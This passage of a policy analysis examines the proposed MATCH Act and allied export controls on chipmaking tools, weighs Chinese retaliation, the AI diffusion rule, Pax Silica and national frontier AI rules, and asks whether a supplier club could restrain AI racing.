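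The easiest solution is for the president not to enforce the law, which Sjoerdsma described as a choice the administration could make. The administration might well do so, since it has cleared H200 sales to China, but the Dutch would then depend on one president's goodwill.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan has as much at stake as the Netherlands in some respects. The bill would cover Nikon's immersion machines and much of Tokyo Electron's range, and the servicing of both. But Japan needs the American alliance more than any European country does, since it faces China directly. It has also kept moving closer to American policy. In 2025 it required licences for more chip-related goods and added Chinese organisations to its list of risky buyers. Tokyo might therefore accept a servicing rule more readily than The Hague, if it could again write the rule in its own name and without mentioning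 China.

South Korea's main concern is its factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. By common estimates, each factory makes about 40% of its company's total output of that product. Both need a steady supply of foreign tools. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced the end of the companies' open-ended permission to import American tools, and it later replaced that permission with one-year approvals. The MATCH Act would protect the companies' investment by exempting existing plants, but it would not exempt new plants or plants sold to Chinese owners. South Korea also makes some chip tools, so Washington might count it among the allies that have to match American rules.

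Taiwan has the least to lose from controls on chipmaking tools and has been the most willing to act. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need a licence to supply them. TSMC's plant in Nanjing is small compared with its factories at home. Taiwan also depends on American arms to deter a Chinese attack, so it can hardly risk a public quarrel with Washington over servicing rules.

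South Korea and Taiwan were not party to the 2023 understanding, although a club that withheld finished chips could not work without both. Both are already subject to rules they did not help write.

### What each country would lose

Rounded figures from the companies' own reports divide the five largest toolmakers' $38 billion of sales to China in 2024 as follows.

| Country | Toolmakers | Sales to China, 2024 | Share of their revenue | Share of national GDP |
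|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | About $20 billion | About 40% | 0.07% |
| Netherlands | ASML | About $11 billion | 36% | 0.9% |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron | About $7 billion | Over 40% | 0.2% |

The American companies sell the most, but the Dutch stake is about 13 times the American one as a share of GDP. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that chipmaking tools are the largest Dutch export to China, the second-largest Japanese one and the third-largest American one. The GDP column somewhat overstates the Dutch loss, because much of a machine's price goes to suppliers in Germany, the United States and elsewhere.

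The MATCH Act would not remove all of these sales, though IO+ reports that it could cost ASML up to $9 billion. The American companies would lose some sales too, but they have already lost the servicing work at advanced Chinese factories, and the act would place the same limits on their foreign competitors.

### How China can retaliate

Toolmakers lose sales under export controls, but Chinese retaliation can hurt anyone. China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and most of its refined germanium, which are used in specialised chips and optical equipment. It began requiring export licences for both in 2023, then banned their export to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 during the trade truce.

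Rare earths give China more leverage. These metals go into the strong magnets in electric cars, weapons and ASML's machines. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets. In October 2025 it announced rules that copied the American ones. A foreign-made product would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of its value, and officials would examine applications for advanced chips and chipmaking tools case by case. Beijing suspended these rules as well, but it showed that it can claim control over goods made abroad, as Washington does.

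Companies could also face heavy penalties under decrees that Beijing issued in 2026 if they break a contract to obey another country's sanctions, according to IO+. If ASML stopped servicing a machine under a contract with a Chinese factory, it could be penalised in China, but if it continued, it would break American law. A European Blocking Statute order would then put Brussels on Beijing's side against the American rules, a position most European governments want to avoid. The Chinese government has condemned the MATCH Act as "technological terrorism", tv3.lt reports.

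Retaliation can also tempt allies to undercut one another. In 2023, Chinese regulators investigated the American memory maker Micron, and in May China barred its products from important infrastructure. Micron's South Korean rivals, Samsung and SK hynix, stood to gain from the ban. While the investigation was under way, the Financial Times reported that the United States had asked South Korea to urge both companies not to fill any gap in the Chinese market.

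But retaliation becomes less effective over time, as export controls do. After China cut off rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japanese companies found other suppliers and reduced China's share of their rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. Holding back on chip controls doesn't guarantee that an ally will avoid Chinese trade restrictions either. In January 2026 China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces over the prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, which were unrelated to chip tools.

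### The sponsors' case

Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that American restrictions are stricter than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". In the same statement, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation accuses foreign suppliers of free-riding, taking over sales that American companies have had to give up, and delaying their alignment with American rules. The House committee's sales data give these complaints some support, since they show non-American toolmakers selling more to restricted Chinese companies as American rules tightened.

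A small example shows why uneven rules are unstable. Suppose two countries each earn 10 from selling tools to China. If one withholds its tools and nobody replaces them, both countries gain security worth 8. If the other keeps selling, it replaces half of the withheld tools, which earns it another 5 and cuts the security gain to 4. Each country's result, compared with a world without controls, is then:

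| | The other country withholds | The other country sells |
|---|---|---|
| It withholds | 8 + 8 − 10 = 6 | 4 − 10 = −6 |
| It sells | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0 |

Both countries do better if both withhold than if both sell, but each does better by selling, whatever the other decides. So the sponsors are right that good intentions won't hold the group together. A penalty of more than 3 on selling would lead a country to withhold if it expected the other to do the same. This is the theory behind both the MATCH Act and climate clubs.

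A payment would have the same effect as a penalty. If the first country paid the second 4 to withhold, the second would get 10 instead of 9, and the first would still have 2, which is better than the −6 from withholding alone. Chinese retaliation makes both methods harder. If each withholding country loses 5 to retaliation, the gain from acting together falls from 6 to 1, and it would take a penalty or payment of more than 8 to persuade a country not to sell. The first country could not afford such a payment out of a gain of 1. It might still threaten a penalty, since it would lose nothing unless it had to carry out the threat.

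In reality the gains are unequal. The United States competes with China for military and AI leadership and probably values the delay far more than the Netherlands does, so it could pay more than the example suggests. The Netherlands bears a much larger cost for its size. Economists would expect the member that gains most to compensate the one that loses most, but the MATCH Act instead threatens the Dutch and protects the position of American toolmakers.

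### Whether pressure works

It is unclear from past cases whether American pressure holds a coalition together. It failed within months in 1982, and in 1987 it made Japan enforce a rule that Japan had already accepted. In 2024 the Dutch took over licensing of older immersion machines after Washington had claimed that authority, which suggests that pressure can also produce a new rule. But that rule was narrow, American officials made no public demand, and the Dutch ended up in charge of it.

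The MATCH Act keeps the last of these features, since an ally that complies can license its own companies. Otherwise it looks more like 1982, because the demand is public, Dutch ministers have said in Beijing and Brussels that they will decide for themselves, and other European governments have sided with them. If the Dutch prime minister gave way in August 2027, he would have to justify adopting the terms of a bill he had called imprudent.

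An open break still seems unlikely. ASML needs American parts, the Netherlands and Japan both rely on American protection, and neither wants China to have the best chips. The greater risk is that allies grudgingly pass the required rules but put little effort into finding violations. American officials would have trouble knowing how hard Dutch inspectors, for example, were looking.

The Dutch could avoid most of this by acting before the deadline. Requiring licences for servicing at advanced Chinese factories would close the largest gap in the allies' rules, and The Hague could present it as its own decision, as it did in 2024. Washington could make that easier by giving the Netherlands and Japan a say over American chip sales to China, as they would have had under CoCom.

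## Would the club restrict its own AI developers?

The 2023 controls do not restrict the members' own AI developers. To turn the controls into a restriction on frontier AI, the allies would have to make access to chips or tools depend on whether the buyer's country regulates AI, and then accept the same regulation themselves.

The United States could restrict foreign AI developers much more easily than its own. The Commerce Department can already attach conditions to exports, so it could demand AI rules from Malaysia or France without a vote in Congress. But export law doesn't cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas, and limiting what that buyer trains would probably take a new statute. If the government relied on its export powers, it could end up regulating frontier developers in almost every country except the United States.

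### The AI diffusion rule

The United States came closest to attaching such conditions in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that divided countries into three tiers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limits in numbers of advanced chips, roughly H100 equivalents.

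| Tier | Countries | Access to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No limit for companies based there |
| Middle | Most of the world | 50,000 per country, plus up to 320,000 over two years for each approved company; small orders exempt |
| Restricted | China, Russia and about twenty others | Refusal by default |

Under the rule (BIS, 2025), a company from an allied country could win trusted status and build data centres in the middle tier, but it could put at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries and the United States, and at most 7% in any one country there. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home. Approved companies also needed permission to train a frontier model outside the allied group, or to rent out chips so that an outsider could train one. The rule counted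 a model as frontier if its developer kept the weights private and training it took at least 10²⁶ operations.

The security conditions required operators to meet the American government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Operators needed round-the-clock guards, or alarms with a 15-minute response. They also had to vet staff, store weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave those machines. These measures protect chips and weights from theft, but they don't require a developer to find out whether its model could help somebody make a pathogen, or to stop training if it could.

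The law firm Steptoe notes in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* that the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on chips under American jurisdiction. A French company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Paris would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company, and officials would have refused the licence by default.

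But any developer could escape the control by publishing its weights. The rule also exempted any model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, so each strong open release would have raised the threshold. As a safety measure, the rule should have been stricter on published weights than on private ones, because a developer can't recall weights after publishing them.

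If Congress had limited training and the 18 allies had copied the limit, the rule would still have made it hard for developers to relocate, because few chips would have been available elsewhere. The White House wanted the opposite result and described its aim as "keeping frontier training at home". One clause did tie foreign limits to American ones. BIS would stop foreign data centres from selling access to finished models only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. If the same principle had applied to training, the rule would have looked much more like an allied club.

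The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The agency promised a replacement, and the closest is probably the much narrower November 2026 rule on foreign data centres.

The complaint about second-tier status has some merit. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle tier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the caps would push such countries towards open-source AI, where China was the most prolific contributor. The rule set no criteria for joining the top tier. A government could double its national cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. The extra 50,000 chips would have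 cost about $1.5 billion at 2025 prices, so permission to buy them had some value. BIS could have asked for a frontier AI law in exchange, but demanding one would have been awkward when the United States had none.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has since built its own group, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chains behind AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founders in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, 25 countries had signed the group's declaration. Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the Netherlands as a member in June. Taiwan has endorsed the declaration without signing it, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. All five states that Belfield thought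 essential to a chip agreement are therefore in the group or close to it.

Some commentators already call it a "club" that could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), though the State Department has always presented it as more about AI than chips. On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign.

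The declaration commits its signatories to protecting sensitive technologies from theft, illicit transfer and hostile buyers, and to protecting infrastructure such as ports and power supplies from disruption. The parts closest to AI safety are a reference to technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could endanger the participants and a planned working group on security and resilience. The declaration doesn't require members' own AI developers to test models, report accidents or stay below any limit, and it doesn't require members to refuse chips to anyone. According to Mondaq, the original declaration doesn't appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would.

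Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, wants people to appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology", according to IANS' *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). Another planned working group will cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks", so members may coordinate to loosen AI rules more readily than to tighten them.

A later American government could try to add safety duties, since the club would already have members, meetings and a habit of cooperating on enforcement. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates would be particularly useful members, because developers trying to escape a limit on training would look for large data centres in places like these. But these countries joined a grouping that promised investment and access to technology. A training limit would be a new bargain, and Washington would have more governments to persuade as more countries joined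 for other reasons.

### What binds developers now

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

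The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

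| Where | Main rule | What it requires of frontier developers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | White House accord | Four layers of checks, by promise | None |
| American states | Laws in California, New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents; safety audits in Illinois | Mainly fines |
| European Union | AI Act | Testing and risk reduction for the largest general-purpose models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover; the European Commission can restrict a model or order it off the EU market |
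| Japan | AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Cooperation with government policy | None |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk assessment and safety measures for models above 10²⁶ operations | Fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, after a grace period |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025 | General principles, mostly addressed to government | None |

None of these rules caps the size or pace of training. The European Commission's power to take a model off the market comes closest to a frontier AI restriction. It covers American models sold in Europe, but not a model that a company in California trains and keeps for its own research.

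Companies that agree to limit themselves may also break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI developers' alleged coordination to "pace" development. A statute would remove that risk, so companies that want to slow down have a reason to support one.

### Racing and restraint

Sceptics of an allied club argue that governments cooperating to win a race will not slow their own AI developers. Official statements support this view, including the Biden White House's on frontier training and Helberg's on the lack of a ceiling.

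Denying chips to rivals can even speed up AI development in member countries. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to another customer, usually an American one. If Chinese buyers would have taken 10 of every 100 chips, and American developers take 8 of those 10 once the sale is illegal, rivals train less but total training worldwide stays about the same. The total falls only if members also limit their own training, or if lower demand leads factories to make fewer chips.

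Advocates such as Amodei reply that denying chips to rivals would let the club's members slow their own AI development without falling behind. On this view, the club is a necessary first step toward a slowdown but doesn't guarantee one.

A model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), helps to show where the two sides part. Teams race to build a powerful AI system, and each can go faster by taking less care. Safety runs from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). The lead is the amount of safety that the follower would have to give up to overtake. Enmity also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing: at 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If each team knows the other's position, the leader can be only as careful as this allows:

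leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. If it stays behind, the leader has a 0.6 chance of success, and that success is worth 0.5 to the follower, so its expected payoff is again 0.3. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would if the leader took any more care, so the leader does not raise its safety above 0.6.

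Chip controls that raise the lead to 0.45 would let the leader raise its safety level to 0.9. But if the controls also convinced the follower that it was in a fight for survival, and enmity rose to 1, the safety level would fall to 0.45, lower than without the controls. If the lead and enmity rose by the same percentage, the safety level would not change. Because the leader's safety level depends on the follower's enmity, how China interprets the controls affects how careful the Americans can be. A club that offered China a way to join might keep enmity lower than one that openly aimed to beat it.

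The model assumes that teams can measure the lead and that the leader will spend it on safety, which sceptics doubt. It also omits negotiations and competition between companies inside the leading country. An American developer with a comfortable lead over China may be only a month ahead of a rival in San Francisco, and only a domestic rule would address that, because chip controls do not affect competition between American companies.

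The sceptics have some historical support. By late 1961 American officials knew that they had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union, yet they went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The two countries first agreed to limit such weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up. The comparison is loose, since a lead in missiles didn't give the United States time to make missiles safer.

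The more recent American record is mixed. The Biden administration tightened chip controls in October 2022, and a year later it issued an executive order requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share safety test results. So a government trying to hold back China did put a duty on its own companies, though a light one. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 but kept the chip controls.

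### What suppliers could withhold from the United States

American developers depend on the same foreign suppliers as everyone else, so in principle the allies could refuse chips or tools to the United States until it restricted frontier AI. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour and colleagues, proposes a similar but broader plan, in which a coalition of middle powers would give up the most dangerous AI development, check each other's compliance, and use trade restrictions to push the superpowers to join.

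The suppliers differ in how quickly they could hurt American developers and in what they would risk.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | How soon American developers would feel it | What it needs from Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | AI chips and packaging | Within months | Arms to deter a Chinese attack |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Within months | Troops and nuclear protection against North Korea |
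| Japan | Chemicals and coating equipment for chip factories | Months for chemicals, years for equipment | Troops and nuclear protection against China and North Korea |
| Netherlands | EUV machines and their servicing | Years for new machines, sooner for servicing | NATO protection and parts for ASML |

Taiwan and South Korea could act fastest, but they are also among the countries least able to oppose Washington. Taiwan would risk its survival by slowing down American AI companies, many of which are TSMC's best customers. The Netherlands is safer from attack, but its main means of pressure works slowly, and ASML would lose its customers in Arizona, Texas and Oregon.

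The United States could not easily cut off TSMC in return, because it needs the chips. It would more likely use tariffs and threaten to withdraw military support. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on exports of American chips against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Under that threat, a country could lose access to chips because it had regulated American technology companies, which is close to the reverse of what club advocates want.

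A precedent for using chip supplies against an ally is also discouraging. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its licensing of three chipmaking materials sold to South Korea. Korean chip factories kept running, and their owners looked for other suppliers. Japan eased the controls in 2023, when relations improved.

Allies successfully defied Washington over trade with China in 1957 and the Siberian pipeline in 1982. Both times they refused to follow an American rule and protected their own exports. Withholding chips from the United States would mean giving up exports to impose a rule on the Americans, which is much harder to sustain. Even a united group of suppliers would probably split as soon as Washington offered one of them an exemption.

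The allies have a better chance if they ask for something while Washington wants something from them, as it does with the MATCH Act. Full Dutch and Japanese cooperation would be worth more to the United States than grudging compliance, so the two governments could ask for binding safety tests for American frontier models in return. Congress could write both sides of that bargain, since it is also considering the FRONTIER Act. But there is little sign that the allies want this. The Dutch government's public objections to the MATCH Act concern jurisdiction and ASML's business, and Japan has no binding safety tests of its own.

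Suppliers could be more useful after the United States had restricted itself, because they would then be defending a rule that Washington had already accepted, as Japan had accepted the rule at issue in the Toshiba affair. If Congress passed a limit on frontier training and the allies adopted it too, they could make their export controls on China depend on the United States keeping the limit. If a later president abandoned it, Dutch and Japanese officials could start approving sales to Chinese factories again. That threat is easier to believe than a Taiwanese chip embargo, because carrying it out would earn the allies money and hurt American policy towards China, which both parties in Washington care about. The MATCH Act would weaken the threat by requiring the Commerce Department to impose American controls on any ally that resumed sales.
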